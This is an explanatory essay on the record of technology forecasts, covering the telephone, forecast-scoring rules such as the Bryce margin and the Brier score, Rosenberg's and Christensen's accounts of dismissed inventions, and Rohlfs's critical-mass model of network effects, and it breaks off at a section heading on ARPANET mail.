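# Why Observers Misjudge Which AI Capabilities Will Matter: Lessons from the Record of Technology Forecasts

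## What a technology forecast predicts and how it is scored

A technology forecast is a statement about what a new machine or method will do and what will result from it. Governments and companies use forecasts to decide what to fund, and engineers and journalists make them too. Some old forecasts now look foolish. Many people argue that observers of artificial intelligence (AI) are repeating the mistake by dismissing abilities that will later matter a great deal, while others think the more common mistake is to expect too much too soon. Both sides appeal to history, and it is hard to say which is right without first defining what counts as a wrong forecast.

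The usual definitions of technology forecasting are incomplete. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) defines it as predicting the "invention, timing, characteristics, dimensions, performance, or rate of diffusion" of something useful. This covers whether a technology will exist, how good it will be and how fast it will spread, but not what people will do with it or what difference that will make. Some of the most interesting forecasting errors are about use and its effects.

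### Four questions about the telephone

Alexander Graham Bell received the first US patent for a telephone in 1876. Anyone forecasting its future that year had to answer four questions. Will it work? How well will it work, and by when? What will people use it for? How much will that use change the way they live?

The easiest question to settle was whether the telephone would work, because early telephones already did, though poorly. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Texting Isn’t the First New Technology Thought to Impair Social Skills*, the line crackled and the battery leaked acid, but people blocks or miles apart could talk to each other. Making the telephone work well took decades. Elon University's history of the telephone dates the first transcontinental line in the United States to 1915.

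The telephone industry itself misjudged what the telephone was for. The economist Nathan Rosenberg recounts in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996) that people first thought of it as a kind of talking telegraph for business, useful for exchanging things like the terms of a contract. Bell's own patent was titled "Improvements in Telegraphy". But subscribers also used the telephone to socialize. A telephone manager who surveyed calls in 1909 disapprovingly classed 30% of them as "idle gossip", averaging seven and a half minutes each. The sociologist Claude Fischer says in WNYC Studios' *Smooth Operator* that the companies told customers to keep their calls short for about half a century. They changed course in the 1920s, when AT&T decided that it could make money from social calls.

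People expected the telephone to spread democracy, empty the cities, help both criminals and the police, and end loneliness and war. Others feared that it would break up home life. Smithsonian magazine, following Fischer, concludes that neither the utopians nor the pessimists were right.

A forecaster can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. John J. Carty, later AT&T's chief engineer, wrote in 1891 that telephony without wires was an interesting possibility, limited in theory only by the curve of the earth. He was right, about two decades before a working device existed. By 1915 engineers had made it work over long distances, and Carty forecast that it would mainly serve places wires couldn't reach and would feed calls into the wired system. That forecast eventually proved wrong as mobile phones spread. In a forecast that Smithsonian magazine dates to 1907, he also expected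 a world telephone system to give all peoples a common language, or at least a common understanding of languages, and to join them in "one brotherhood", but the First World War began seven years later.

A forecast can also get the uses nearly right and the technology wrong. Pew Research Center looked back at a 1982 report predicting that by 1998 many households would send messages, look up information and shop electronically through teletext and videotex, systems that sent pages of text to televisions or special terminals. The internet did not yet exist in 1982, and its ancestor, ARPANET, had fewer than 300 host computers.

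A machine can meet its technical targets and still disappoint. Rosenberg's example is Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which flew superbly but cost British and French taxpayers the equivalent of several billion dollars.

*Feasibility* is whether anyone can make a technology work at all. *Performance* is how well or how cheaply it does a measured task. *Consequence* is how widely people use it and how much that use changes, so it covers both of the later questions about the telephone. A *dismissal* is a judgment, made before the outcome is known, that a technology will have little use or importance. William Preece, chief engineer of the British Post Office, came close to one in 1878 when he said that Americans needed telephones more than the British did, since Britain had plenty of messengers and errand boys. He doubted the telephone's consequence rather than its feasibility, so evidence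 of a clearer line or a better battery would not necessarily have changed his mind.

A technology's consequence also depends on things outside the device. A *complement* is another invention, skill, investment or institution that makes a technology more valuable. The telephone's first great complement was the switchboard, which let one subscriber reach many others. The laser did little for telephone calls until engineers had good optical fibre. An *ecosystem* is the set of products, firms, standards and users that build on a technology. For the telephone, it came to include exchanges, operators, directories and eventually fax machines. A *network effect* occurs when a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. A single telephone is useless, but each new subscriber gives all the others another person to call.

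Some evidence suggests that forecasters find it harder to predict a technology's consequences than to predict the technology itself. *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (The Frailest Thing, 2018) quotes the historian Jill Lepore, who reviewed a set of predictions from 1968 and concluded that most of the machines people expected now exist, but that most of them have had consequences "wildly different" from those people expected. One of the 1968 forecasters, J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs, foresaw that sending pictures and text would become almost as universal as the telephone, but added, "What all this will do to the world I cannot guess." Lepore's verdict is a historian's reading of one set of predictions, not a count of hits, which would require deciding in advance what qualifies as a hit.

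### Scoring a date

Impressions are a poor way to judge old forecasts because people who know an outcome tend to think it was more foreseeable than it was (*hindsight bias*). Rosenberg warns that laughing at earlier generations for missing "the obvious, as we see it today" would be a "mistaken conceit". A written rule for scoring forecasts removes some of the temptation to judge them by hindsight.

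*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) describes one such rule in detail. Mullins's firm, Bryce Space and Technology, did the work for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker that wanted to know how far to trust forecasts of ten years or more. The analysts took 769 forecasts from 16 documents, most of them from the 1960s to the 1980s, and were able to check 435 of the forecasts.

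Under the Bryce rule, a forecast succeeds if the event happens within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted year. A forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 covers ten years, so the margin is three years, and the forecast succeeds if the event happens between 1997 and 2003. When a forecaster gave a range of years, the analysts used that range.

The margin grows with the forecast's length, which makes distant forecasts easier to get right by luck. To calculate the chance of a lucky success, Mullins assumed that an event was equally likely to happen in any year of a 59-year span (36 years for the longest forecast in the trimmed data, plus 23 for the largest error). A ten-year forecast has a target seven calendar years wide, so a blind guess has a 7/59 chance of hitting it, or about 12%. For a thirty-year forecast, the target is 19 years wide and the chance is about 32%.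 The average for forecasts of one to 36 years is 21%, so a success rate has to exceed that to beat chance. The choice of a 30% margin is, as Mullins says, subjective. A blind guess would succeed about 2% of the time with no margin and 60% of the time with a margin of 100%.

Scoring a forecast only as a success or failure leaves out the size and direction of its error, so Mullins also used two other measures. *Signed error* is the year the event happened minus the year the forecaster predicted. If someone predicted a technology for 1990 and it emerged in 1987, the signed error is −3 years, and the forecaster was too pessimistic. If it had emerged in 1998, the signed error would have been +8 years, and the forecaster would have been too optimistic. *Absolute error* is the size of the error without its sign. Someone who predicts one event eight years too early and another eight years too late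 has an average signed error of zero and an average absolute error of eight years.

Both measures have a gap that flatters optimists. Mullins gives the example of flying cars. A forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 was correct, since people had built some. A forecast that they would be commonplace by 2010 was wrong, and in 2018 there was still no date on which it had come true, so it had no error in years. It counts as a failure, but it drops out of the averages, along with every other forecast whose event has not arrived. An average signed error near zero is therefore compatible with quite a lot of over-optimism. (The two flying-car forecasts are also about different things, feasibility in one case and consequence in the other.)

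Much of the work of scoring a forecast is deciding what the forecaster meant. Bryce's analysts kept a dictionary in which "soon" means one to five years, "several" means four to ten and "substantial" growth means more than 30%. Some forecasts were still unclear. One from 1964 predicted that soldiers would use a lightweight, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, but the bazooka had existed since 1942, and the analysts could only suppose that they had misunderstood the forecast.

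The data provide little evidence on whether people dismiss important technologies. The analysts excluded causal forecasts, of the form "because of X, Y will happen", which they said nobody can verify. The collection also contained no negative forecasts, which predict that something will *not* happen before a certain date, and many dismissals take that form. A collection like this one can show whether people expected an event too early or too late, but it provides very little information about people who didn't expect it at all.

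### Scoring a probability

The Bryce rule also converts probabilities into yes-or-no predictions. The analysts counted a chance of 60% or more as a prediction that the event would happen and a chance of 40% or less as a prediction that it would not, and they discarded anything in between. A forecaster who said 60% therefore got the same score as one who said 99%.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, keeps the difference. Write *p* for the probability the forecaster gave, and let *o* equal 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The penalty is

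(*p* − *o*)²

and the forecaster's score is the average penalty over many forecasts, so lower is better. Giving 10% to an event that then happens costs (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81. Giving 10% to an event that does not happen costs (0.1 − 0)², or 0.01. Saying 50% costs 0.25 whatever happens. (Some forecasting tournaments add up the penalties for "yes" and "no" separately, which doubles all these numbers.)

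Squaring the error prevents forecasters from gaining, on average, by exaggerating or hedging. If the true chance of an event is *q*, a forecaster who says *p* has an expected penalty of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*.

Suppose someone gives each of ten inventions a 10% chance of reaching mass use, and one of them does. The squared error is 0.81 for that one and 0.01 for each of the other nine, an average of 0.09. Someone who had said 30% every time would have averaged a worse 0.13. Yet the first forecaster is the one who will later be quoted in a list of embarrassing predictions. A single dismissal of a technology that later mattered is weak evidence of bad judgment unless we also know what else the person dismissed.

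The *base rate* is how often something happens across a whole class of cases. Rosenberg observes that the vast majority of attempts at innovation fail. A habitual sceptic who knows only that can earn a respectable Brier score despite being badly wrong in a few cases. To show insight into particular technologies, a forecaster has to score better than someone who always quotes the base rate.

Forecasts can be judged by standards other than accuracy. The National Research Council's committee preferred to call a forecast successful if the decisions based on it turn out better than they would have without it. That seems right for whoever is paying for the forecast, but it requires knowing what the decision-maker would otherwise have done, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish that for several hundred old forecasts.

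### Why consequence is harder to score

Forecasts of a technology's performance usually have a unit, so they can be scored without a theory of society. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences judged gas turbines impractical for aircraft because it estimated that they would have to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower. Rosenberg reports that within a year the British were running one that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower, which means the committee's estimate was off by a factor of nearly forty.

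AI has many such measures. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems, and a forecast that some system will reach 90% on a named benchmark by a named year is about as easy to check as any forecast. A forecast that AI will transform office work is harder to score because it has no unit of measurement. One scorer might count the people who use AI, another might look at wages or output per hour, and they could reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake. Forecasts about the telephone have the same problem. The Bell system had 5.8 million telephones by 1910, which shows how far it had spread, but no count of telephones can show whether they had made people less lonely. Crediting the telephone with any such change is the kind of causal claim that Bryce's analysts set aside.

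A technology's consequences also come late, so a forecast's score depends on when it is judged. In the manager's 1909 survey, gossip still made up only three calls in ten, and the forecast that the telephone would be a business tool looked sound. Electricity's effects took longer to appear. Rosenberg dates the electric age from the dynamos of the early 1880s, but finds that electrified factories did not show significant growth in measured productivity until the 1920s, because owners had to redesign their buildings around the new power source and were reluctant to scrap plants that still ran. Only a quarter of US factories used electric power in 1910, but three-quarters did by 1930. A forecast made in 1882 that electricity would raise factory productivity by 1902 would have been scored as a failure, even if the Bryce rule had extended the deadline by six years to 1908.

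## The view that observers dismiss technologies that later matter

People who hold this view often support it with a list of foolish quotations. Rosenberg gave a better argument in 1996, which explains why well-informed people tend to underrate an invention that already works. He disagreed with the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who thought that an invention's first commercial success settled the big uncertainties and left the rest to "mere imitators". Rosenberg thought that a new set of uncertainties begins at about that point. Engineers know that the device works, but nobody knows yet what people will do with it, how cheap it will get or what else someone will have to invent first.

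Rosenberg gives five reasons why it is hard to predict which technologies will matter. New technologies arrive in crude form, they need complements, they belong to systems that nobody has built yet, people find uses for them outside their first field, and they have to meet needs that nobody has identified.

### Crude beginnings and missing complements

ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, was more than 100 feet long and ran on 18,000 vacuum tubes, so it was bound to be unreliable. In 1949 Thomas Watson Sr., the president of IBM, rejected the idea of a large market for computers, and the usual opinion was that a few machines would be enough for the whole world. (The popular quotation in which Watson puts the number at five is doubtful.) Rosenberg partly defends Watson, because the market for machines like ENIAC was tiny. But Watson failed to foresee that computers would become far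 smaller, cheaper and more reliable, and faster by many orders of magnitude. Yet most research money goes into improvement of that kind. In the company surveys that Rosenberg cites, around 80% of research and development spending went to products that already existed.

Rosenberg explains the 1940 committee's mistake about aircraft gas turbines in the same way. The committee estimated that a turbine would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, which looked hopeless because piston engines weighed only slightly more than one. But this may be a poor example of failing to foresee improvement. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Jet Engine Race . . . And How We Lost* dates the first run of a German jet engine to March 1937 and the first test of Frank Whittle's English one to a month later. The committee was wrong about the current state of the technology as well as its future, though its members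 may have had no way of knowing that.

The laser is a better case, and here the missing piece was a different invention, the optical fibre needed to carry its beam. Bell Labs, the research arm of the US telephone company, at first refused to patent the laser. The physicist Charles Townes, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on it, recalled the patent department explaining that optical waves "had never been of any importance to communications". This was true, as the optical fibre of the early 1960s was too primitive to carry telephone calls. As late as 1981, a book on the telecommunications industry that Rosenberg calls excellent did not discuss fibre at all. The best transatlantic cable of 1966 could carry 138 conversations at once. The first fibre-optic cable across the Atlantic, in 1988, could carry 40,000, and the cables of the early 1990s nearly 1.5 million.

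To see the laser's value to a telephone company, the lawyers would have had to forecast a second invention and guess that someone would combine the two. It seems harsh to call missing that a failure of judgment, but they were wrong to treat "no use that we know of" as "no use" when a patent would have cost the company very little.

The missing complement can be a simple part. Boston Fed's *Perpetual Uncertainty* (1996) recounts how aircraft designers in the 1930s chose between landing gear that folded away and fixed wheels inside streamlined covers. John Northrop chose fixed wheels in 1931 because wind-tunnel tests showed that the covers cut drag almost as much as folding did, and folding wheels would have spoiled the structure of his wings. He had good reasons, but as aircraft got faster, his company gradually came to favor folding gear from 1934. Folding gear still tended to leak hydraulic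 fluid through its leather seals until the rubber O-ring solved the problem in 1940. An independent inventor had developed the O-ring while working on car brakes and patented it in 1937, but manufacturers showed no interest until the wartime aircraft boom.

A technology may also need other users before it becomes useful. A product with network effects may look worthless until it reaches *critical mass*, the level of use above which it grows by itself.

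### Systems that nobody has built yet

People tend to picture a new technology as part of the system they already have. In the 1830s and 1840s they thought of railways as feeders for the canals, useful where the ground was too rough for a canal. In 1915 Carty thought of the wireless telephone as a feeder for the wired network. Rosenberg finds this pattern "time and again". It occurs because the old system already exists, while people would have to imagine all the parts of a new one at once.

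The slow electrification of factories is the best-documented case. In 1900, two decades after the invention of the light bulb, only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive in factories. (The figures come from the economist Paul David's 1990 paper "The Dynamo and the Computer", as cited in Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer and ChatGPT*.) An observer in 1900 could have used these figures to argue that electric power was overrated. Thirty years later, three-quarters of US factories used electric power.

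One of David's two explanations for the delay was factory layout. In a steam-powered factory, a central engine turned heavy overhead shafts, and the machines had to sit close to them. Many owners simply replaced the steam engine with an electric motor. Buteau explains in *New Technologies Take Time to Reach the Productivity Stats* that this produced almost no measurable gain in productivity. The gain came from giving each machine its own small motor, an arrangement called unit drive. Without the shafts, factories could use lighter, single-storey buildings, and managers could arrange the machines in the order that materials moved through the plant.

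The other explanation was the cost of scrapping sound buildings. David found that the early adopters were mostly new industries building their first plants, such as tobacco, fabricated metals and electrical machinery, while older industries waited for their buildings to wear out. So a factory owner could have tried an electric motor in a factory built for steam, measured the result correctly, and concluded that electricity made little difference, without one built for electricity to compare it with.

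Rosenberg used this history to suggest that the computer's great benefits might still be to come, since electricity had needed about 40 years and the microprocessor was only 25 years old. The economist Luc Soete, who replied to Rosenberg at the same conference, asked why the same interval should apply. Computing was getting cheaper faster than electricity had, so one would expect it to spread faster, which would make the missing productivity gains harder to explain as a delay. Soete was right that one case can't show how long other technologies will take, but David's account of the factories still explains why a technology can disappoint people who have actually tried it.

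### Uses that nobody had in mind

Engineers usually invent things to solve a particular problem, and that problem then shapes what people think the invention is. British inventors developed the steam engine to pump water out of flooded mines, and for a long time people regarded it as a pump. Improved versions later drove textile mills, ironworks, railways and ships, and eventually generated electricity. Medicine has many similar cases. Doctors first used beta-blockers for two heart conditions, but by the 1990s they were prescribing them for more than 20, including high blood pressure and alcoholism.

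Even inventors may be no better than anyone else at judging how a technology will be used. In 1956 Howard Aiken, a pioneer of computing at Harvard, said that if a machine for solving differential equations turned out to share its basic logic with a machine for making out department-store bills, it would be "the most amazing coincidence that I have ever encountered". The two did turn out to share their basic logic, because both jobs are computation.

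Guglielmo Marconi expected radio to carry private messages between two points that wires couldn't connect. He expected his customers to be steamship companies, newspapers and navies. For that purpose, it was a defect that anyone with a receiver could listen in. When someone proposed public broadcasting, a man who later became a leader of the industry could think of no regular use for it except Sunday sermons, because only preachers regularly addressed a mass public. David Sarnoff, who had much less technical education than Marconi, imagined news and music in every household, and after the First World War he built the company RCA around the idea.

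Observers sometimes dismiss a technology mainly because they underestimate how far its performance can improve, rather than from the lack of imagination that Rosenberg blames. The US firms RCA and Ampex gave up on the video recorder, which they had conceived as equipment for television stations. Some of their developers saw that households might want one, but by Rosenberg's account they lacked the Japanese firms' confidence that they could make the machine cheap enough and fit enough recording time onto a tape. Matsushita and Sony achieved both through thousands of small improvements.

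Several of Rosenberg's best stories describe a different error from dismissal. Marconi and Aiken both thought their inventions were important but were wrong about what they were important for, whereas Bell's lawyers and Watson thought that something would have little use. Someone who makes Marconi and Aiken's error might even overrate the technology, by expecting too much of a use that never takes off.

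### Nerve and imagination

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), divided failed forecasts into two kinds. A *failure of nerve*, which Clarke thought was more common, occurs when someone has all the relevant facts but cannot see the conclusion that must follow from them. A *failure of imagination* occurs when someone reasons correctly from the known facts, but vital facts are still undiscovered and the person does not admit that they might exist.

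Most of Clarke's failures of nerve concern feasibility, and many came from people who could do the mathematics. In 1926 Professor A. W. Bickerton calculated that a gram of matter needs 15,180 calories to escape the earth's gravity. Nitroglycerine, the most violent explosive he knew, supplies less than 1,500 calories per gram. Since the explosive could not lift even its own weight away from the earth, Bickerton concluded that shooting something at the moon was impossible. His figures were fine, but the fuel doesn't have to escape. It can burn close to the ground and pass its energy to the payload, so a tenfold shortfall means only that each pound of payload needs at least ten pounds of explosive. In 1941 the astronomer J. W. Campbell estimated that a round trip to the moon would take a million tons at take-off for each pound of payload. Clarke put the true figure at about one ton with the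 technology of 1962. Campbell had assumed a wasteful path and a very slow acceleration.

Some sceptics still doubted that a technology would matter after it was shown to work. The astronomer Simon Newcomb argued in an essay that no practical flying machine was possible with known materials and forces. After the Wright brothers flew, he conceded that such machines were possible but said that they would have no practical importance because they could never carry a passenger as well as a pilot.

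Clarke took an example of each failure from William Preece. The failure of nerve was Preece's dismissal of the subdivision of electric light, the use of many small lamps instead of a few huge ones, as an *ignis fatuus* (a will-o'-the-wisp). In a talk around 1970, Clarke used the other term more loosely and called Preece's remark about messenger boys a failure of imagination, because Preece could see the telephone only as a replacement for the boys. Clarke's other example in that talk was the early motor car, which critics had said would have limited use even if it were reliable, because there were no roads outside the cities. The critics had correctly identified a missing complement but wrongly assumed that it would stay missing.

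Clarke campaigned for space flight, admitted that he enjoyed saying "I told you so", and chose cases that suited him. His own forecasts show that nerve and imagination are not enough to forecast well. In the same talk he said that within ten years homes would have a console with a screen, a camera and a keyboard, on which people could read any newspaper in the world. The description was very good, but such devices took decades to become common. He also expected ultra-intelligent machines by about 2001, and thought that a few decades of work could produce an improved chimpanzee to solve the servant shortage.

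After reading many old predictions, the AI safety researcher Luke Muehlhauser formed an impression that fits Clarke's record rather well. He wrote in *Futurism's Track Record* that "elite common sense", the opinion of educated people at a given time, "almost always massively underestimates what will be technologically feasible". In his view, futurists had judged feasibility far more accurately, as long as they respected known physics, but were often too optimistic about dates. They had also shown little ability to predict the long-term social consequences of new technologies, or which working prototypes would make commercial sense and become popular products.

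If that is right, people who don't dismiss a technology as infeasible gain no special insight into its consequences. A reader replying to Muehlhauser gave the example of airships. Writers had discussed them since the late 17th century and were right that people could build them. They also expected airships to capture cities and sink navies, but whether airships could do so depended on mundane details such as the strength of the frame and wind drag.

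Muehlhauser described these as impressions and said that a systematic survey would be expensive. For technologies whose feasibility was still undecided, Muehlhauser looked at how informed opinion had changed. Few intellectuals in 1955 thought that human-level AI was feasible, more did by 1980, and still more did by the time of writing, so Muehlhauser counted the trend in favour of the early believers. AI's progress since then has supported that judgment. As a general method, though, this assumes that later opinion is closer to the truth, and opinion can also follow fashion.

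### Why established firms ignore inferior products

Neither Clarke nor Muehlhauser explains why people with money at stake keep making such mistakes. Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, had an explanation for at least one group of them, the managers of successful firms. *Disruptive Technologies* (Bower and Christensen, 1995) points out that IBM dominated the mainframe market but was years late to minicomputers, which were much simpler to make. Technical weakness was not the reason. Bower and Christensen studied established companies that later lost their lead, and they found that these companies had led their industry in every sort of new technology, even radical ones, whenever existing customers had a use for it.

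The explanation starts with a well-managed firm, which asks its best customers what they want and improves its product accordingly. Then a simpler, cheaper product appears that those customers consider inferior. Its market is small and its profit margins are thin, so the firm funds other projects instead. A newcomer sells it to people the established firm has neglected. Meanwhile, the established product keeps improving until it offers more than many customers can use, which Christensen called *overshoot*. The newcomer's product also improves, and once it is good enough for mainstream customers, they switch to it and pay less.

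In *What Is Disruptive Innovation?*, Christensen, Raynor and McDonald (2015) give photocopiers as an example. Xerox sold expensive machines to large corporations, while school librarians and bowling leagues made do with carbon paper. In the late 1970s other firms began selling them small personal copiers, then gradually moved into Xerox's market. On this theory, managers can dismiss a technology without being stupid or especially prejudiced, because the customers they asked didn't want it.

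Christensen and Raynor offered 77 examples of disruption in two books. Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh checked all of them by interviewing experts on the industries for *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015). The number of experts is 79 in *Debating Disruptive Innovation* (MIT Sloan Management Review) and 82 in King's *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation* (2017). More than half were academics, and the others included financial analysts, industry participants and people who had written industry histories. The interviewers asked whether each case had four features that the theory requires, and did not mention disruption until the end.

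| Feature of the theory | Cases that had it, out of 77 |
|---|---|
| Established firms were steadily improving their products | 53 |
| The improvements overshot what most customers could use | 17 |
| Established firms were able to respond to the newcomer | 47 |
| Established firms floundered as a result | 48 |
| All four | 7 |

Seven out of 77 is a poor result, especially since Christensen and Raynor had picked the cases and King and Baatartogtokh counted a feature as present whenever experts disagreed about it. Even if the four features were unrelated, between four and five cases would have had all four by chance.

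The third row matters most for the question of dismissal because it covers the 30 cases in which the established firms could not have responded, so their decline is not evidence that anyone misjudged the technology. Post offices lost letters to email, but their managers had little control over prices or labour practices and would have needed entirely new skills to compete with an internet company. A researcher who had studied disk drives told King and Baatartogtokh that managers "on average" make the right choices. Firms with suitable abilities tended to adopt the new technology, and weaker ones made what money they could from the old.

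The experts did confirm some dismissals. The meatpackers Swift and Armour discounted boxed beef because the meat was frozen and their own attempts at frozen beef had failed. The disk-drive maker Seagate overlooked the value of 3.5-inch drives and temporarily lost its lead, although Seagate and its rivals responded well to most such threats.

Christensen had a theory of why people dismiss important products, but in his own forecasts he overrated some technologies and dismissed one that mattered. In 1995 he and Bower warned that disk-drive firms were ignoring 1.8-inch drives, just as they had ignored earlier formats. When Gary Marks, a vice president at the drive maker Conner Peripherals, publicly disagreed, they replied that he was making "exactly the mistake we warn against". Twenty years later nobody made 1.8-inch drives, and the larger formats dominated the industry. Christensen's theory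 had led him to treat a correct dismissal as a mistake. Christensen and Raynor predicted in 2003 that ultrasound would displace X-ray imaging, which it had not done by 2015. In 2007 Christensen predicted that the iPhone would not succeed.

King and Baatartogtokh's test has critics. Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) describes their reading of the theory as very literal. In a 2016 debate in the journal that published the test, two of the three contributors, Vázquez Sampere and Bienenstock, disputed their conclusions. A manager could dismiss a newcomer for Christensen's reasons in an industry without overshoot, and that case would fail the test. Christensen and colleagues also argue that success was never part of the definition of disruption. Many online retailers followed a disruptive path in the late 1990s and only a few prospered, which they say only marks the boundary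 of the theory.

That reply protects the theory, but if many products on a disruptive path fail, an established firm that ignores one will often be right. Christensen and colleagues come close to saying this about Netflix, which began by mailing DVDs to film enthusiasts who were willing to wait several days. They write that if Netflix had stayed with that business, Blockbuster's decision to ignore it would not have been a blunder. The decision became a blunder when Netflix moved to streaming. King and Baatartogtokh conclude that the theory is better as a warning than as a prediction, which seems fair.

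### Cases chosen for their success

Rosenberg acknowledges a related weakness in his paper. He calls his evidence "anecdotal" and says that he deliberately chose many of the most important innovations of the 20th century. This is a sensible way to study how people judged successful technologies, but it cannot show how often dismissals are mistaken, because that would require counting all dismissals, including the correct ones. Soete suspected a further bias, that historians may be drawn to technologies whose effects surprised people because important inventions that everyone expected make less interesting stories. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who also replied to Rosenberg, mentioned that 70% of the new products that reach supermarket shelves disappear within 12 months, so someone who dismissed every new product would usually be right.

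Most of Rosenberg's reasons can also explain why observers overestimate a technology. An unforeseen rival can make a technology unimportant, just as an unforeseen complement can make it important. Optical fibre gave the laser its role in telephony, but in the 1980s it also unexpectedly damaged the prospects of communications satellites. Old technologies can also keep improving after a replacement appears. Some of the greatest improvements in wooden sailing ships came between 1850 and 1880, after iron steamships had appeared, and new machinery cut the crews that sailing ships needed by two-thirds. A shipowner who dismissed steam in 1850 would eventually have been wrong, but could still have done well with sailing ships for a few decades.

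Mokyr doubted that people lacked imagination. Writers of the 1950s imagined many things, including routine space travel and governments with total technological control over their citizens, but "imagination had it mostly wrong". Rosenberg's reasons support the view that a technology's consequences are highly uncertain, but not that people generally underrate them.

When a technology has become important, early opinions of it will usually look too low or focused on the wrong use, even if the observers were reasonable, because the improvements, complements and new uses that made it important came later. For the same reason, an objection to the weight, price or reliability of the current version is weak if engineers are already reducing the problem at a steady rate. Soete pointed out that computer chips were improving along a fairly straightforward engineering path, while drug research proceeded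 much more by trial and error. A sceptic in 1996 therefore had less reason to expect chips to stay slow than to doubt a particular new drug.

In a 1994 talk, Rosenberg doubted that either governments or private investors could reliably predict which technologies would succeed, as Stanford News Service's *Humans not great at assessing new technology, economist says* reports. He gave this uncertainty as one reason venture capitalists spread their investments. Two years later he advised governments to fund a varied set of research projects and to avoid committing early to any single large one. He did not conclude that people should be more optimistic about new technologies.

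## The view that observers overlook network effects

A telephone is useful only if other people have telephones. An inventor can't supply those people the way one could supply the missing complements in Rosenberg's stories, such as optical fibre for the laser. Some people argue that observers regularly forget this. On this view, observers try a new product while hardly anyone has it, find it nearly useless, and don't ask what it would be worth if most people had it. People do underrate some products that depend on other users, but the same dependence makes others fail after their makers expected success.

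### Direct and indirect effects

Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, distinguish two main kinds of network effect. A direct effect occurs when users connect with each other, as they do by telephone or fax. An indirect effect occurs when a larger number of users attracts more of something else that each user wants. Someone buying a personal computer in 1985 had a reason to care how many other owners there were, even if they might never contact one, because software firms wrote more programs for popular machines. Similarly, foreign car manufacturers at first sold fewer cars because buyers knew that few garages could repair an unfamiliar model.

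The size of a network depends on which products work together. Several brands of computer ran the CP/M operating system and could share programs, so their owners all belonged to one network. Quadraphonic records (an early form of surround sound) made for one type of player would not play properly on another, so each type had its own, smaller network.

Buyers also have to guess how many other people will buy. Katz and Shapiro show that the same costs and tastes can lead to a market with one firm or several, depending on what buyers expect. If they expect one seller to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it will dominate. This complicates scoring forecasts, because buyers who believe a forecast can help make it true.

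### A model of critical mass

Jeffrey Rohlfs, an economist at Bell Labs, published a theory of demand for communications services in 1974. Schmalensee (2011) explains it in *Jeffrey Rohlfs' 1974 Model of Facebook*. In the theory's simplest version, people care how many others use the service but not who they are.

Suppose that each person has a level of interest *t*, and that the population is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Let *f* be the share of people who already use the product and *p* its price for, say, a month. The product is worth *t* × *f* to each person, so it is worth nothing to someone who would be the only user. A person joins, or stays, if

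*t* × *f* ≥ *p*

This means that everyone whose interest is at least *p*/*f* wants the product. Because interest is spread evenly, those people make up a share 1 − *p*/*f* of the population. Use stops changing when the share who want the product equals the share who have it:

*f* = 1 − *p*/*f*, or *f*(1 − *f*) = *p*

The solutions are

*f* = (1 ± √(1 − 4*p*)) / 2

and there is always another resting point at zero.

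At a price of 0.16, the square root is 0.6, so the two solutions are 20% and 80%. The critical mass is 20%, because use rises towards 80% if it starts above that level and falls to zero if it starts below. If 25% of people use the product, then 1 − 0.16/0.25, or 36%, want it. Once 36% have it, 56% want it, and then 71%. But if only 18% use the product, just 11% think it is worth the price, and once use has fallen to 11%, nobody does.

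| Price | Critical mass | Final use if the product gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 99% |
| 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.15 | 18% | 82% |
| 0.16 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.24 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.26 | none | no lasting market |

A small price change can determine whether a product spreads or fails. A product with 19% use loses all its users at a price of 0.16 but grows to 82% use at 0.15. Near the top of the price range, raising the price from 0.24 to 0.26 takes a product from 60% use to none.

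At prices above 0.25 there is no market, although many people would pay if everyone else did. Suppose a seller gives everyone the product and then charges 0.30 to keep it. At first 70% want to keep it. When the other 30% leave, the product becomes less useful, so only 57% still want it. The share then falls to 48%, 37%, 19% and finally zero.

Early sales are therefore a poor guide to a product's final size. A product with 5% use at a price of 0.16 will disappear if the seller does nothing, but will reach 80% if the seller can push it past 20%. Sales figures can't reveal that threshold, because it depends on what people who have not yet bought the product would pay. Schmalensee points out that nobody knows this for very new products. Rohlfs adds that a real seller has no guarantee that the product is viable at any size.

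Sellers can try to get past the threshold by giving the product away to a chosen group, or by starting with a low price and raising it as use grows. In the model, growth continues as long as the price stays below *f*(1 − *f*), so a seller can charge almost 0.09 when 10% of people use the product and almost 0.21 when 30% do. Rohlfs warned that such promotions could be "ruinous". The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think their colleagues apply the idea of network externalities too widely, and that ownership and contracts can solve many of the supposed problems. For example, a firm that owns a whole network has a reason to subsidize the first users, since it will collect from later ones.

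People usually care who else uses a product, which makes national sales figures even less informative. Rohlfs's theory allows for groups whose members mainly want to reach each other. Suppose there are two pairs of people, and each person wants to talk only to the other member of their pair. If the price is low enough, the service can settle with no users, with either pair, or with all four people. A new service used by 1% of a country might have a few isolated users in every town or nearly everyone at a few universities. Facebook started at universities, a strategy that Schmalensee says "could have been cribbed from" Rohlfs, and overtook the older MySpace.

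### Mail on the ARPANET

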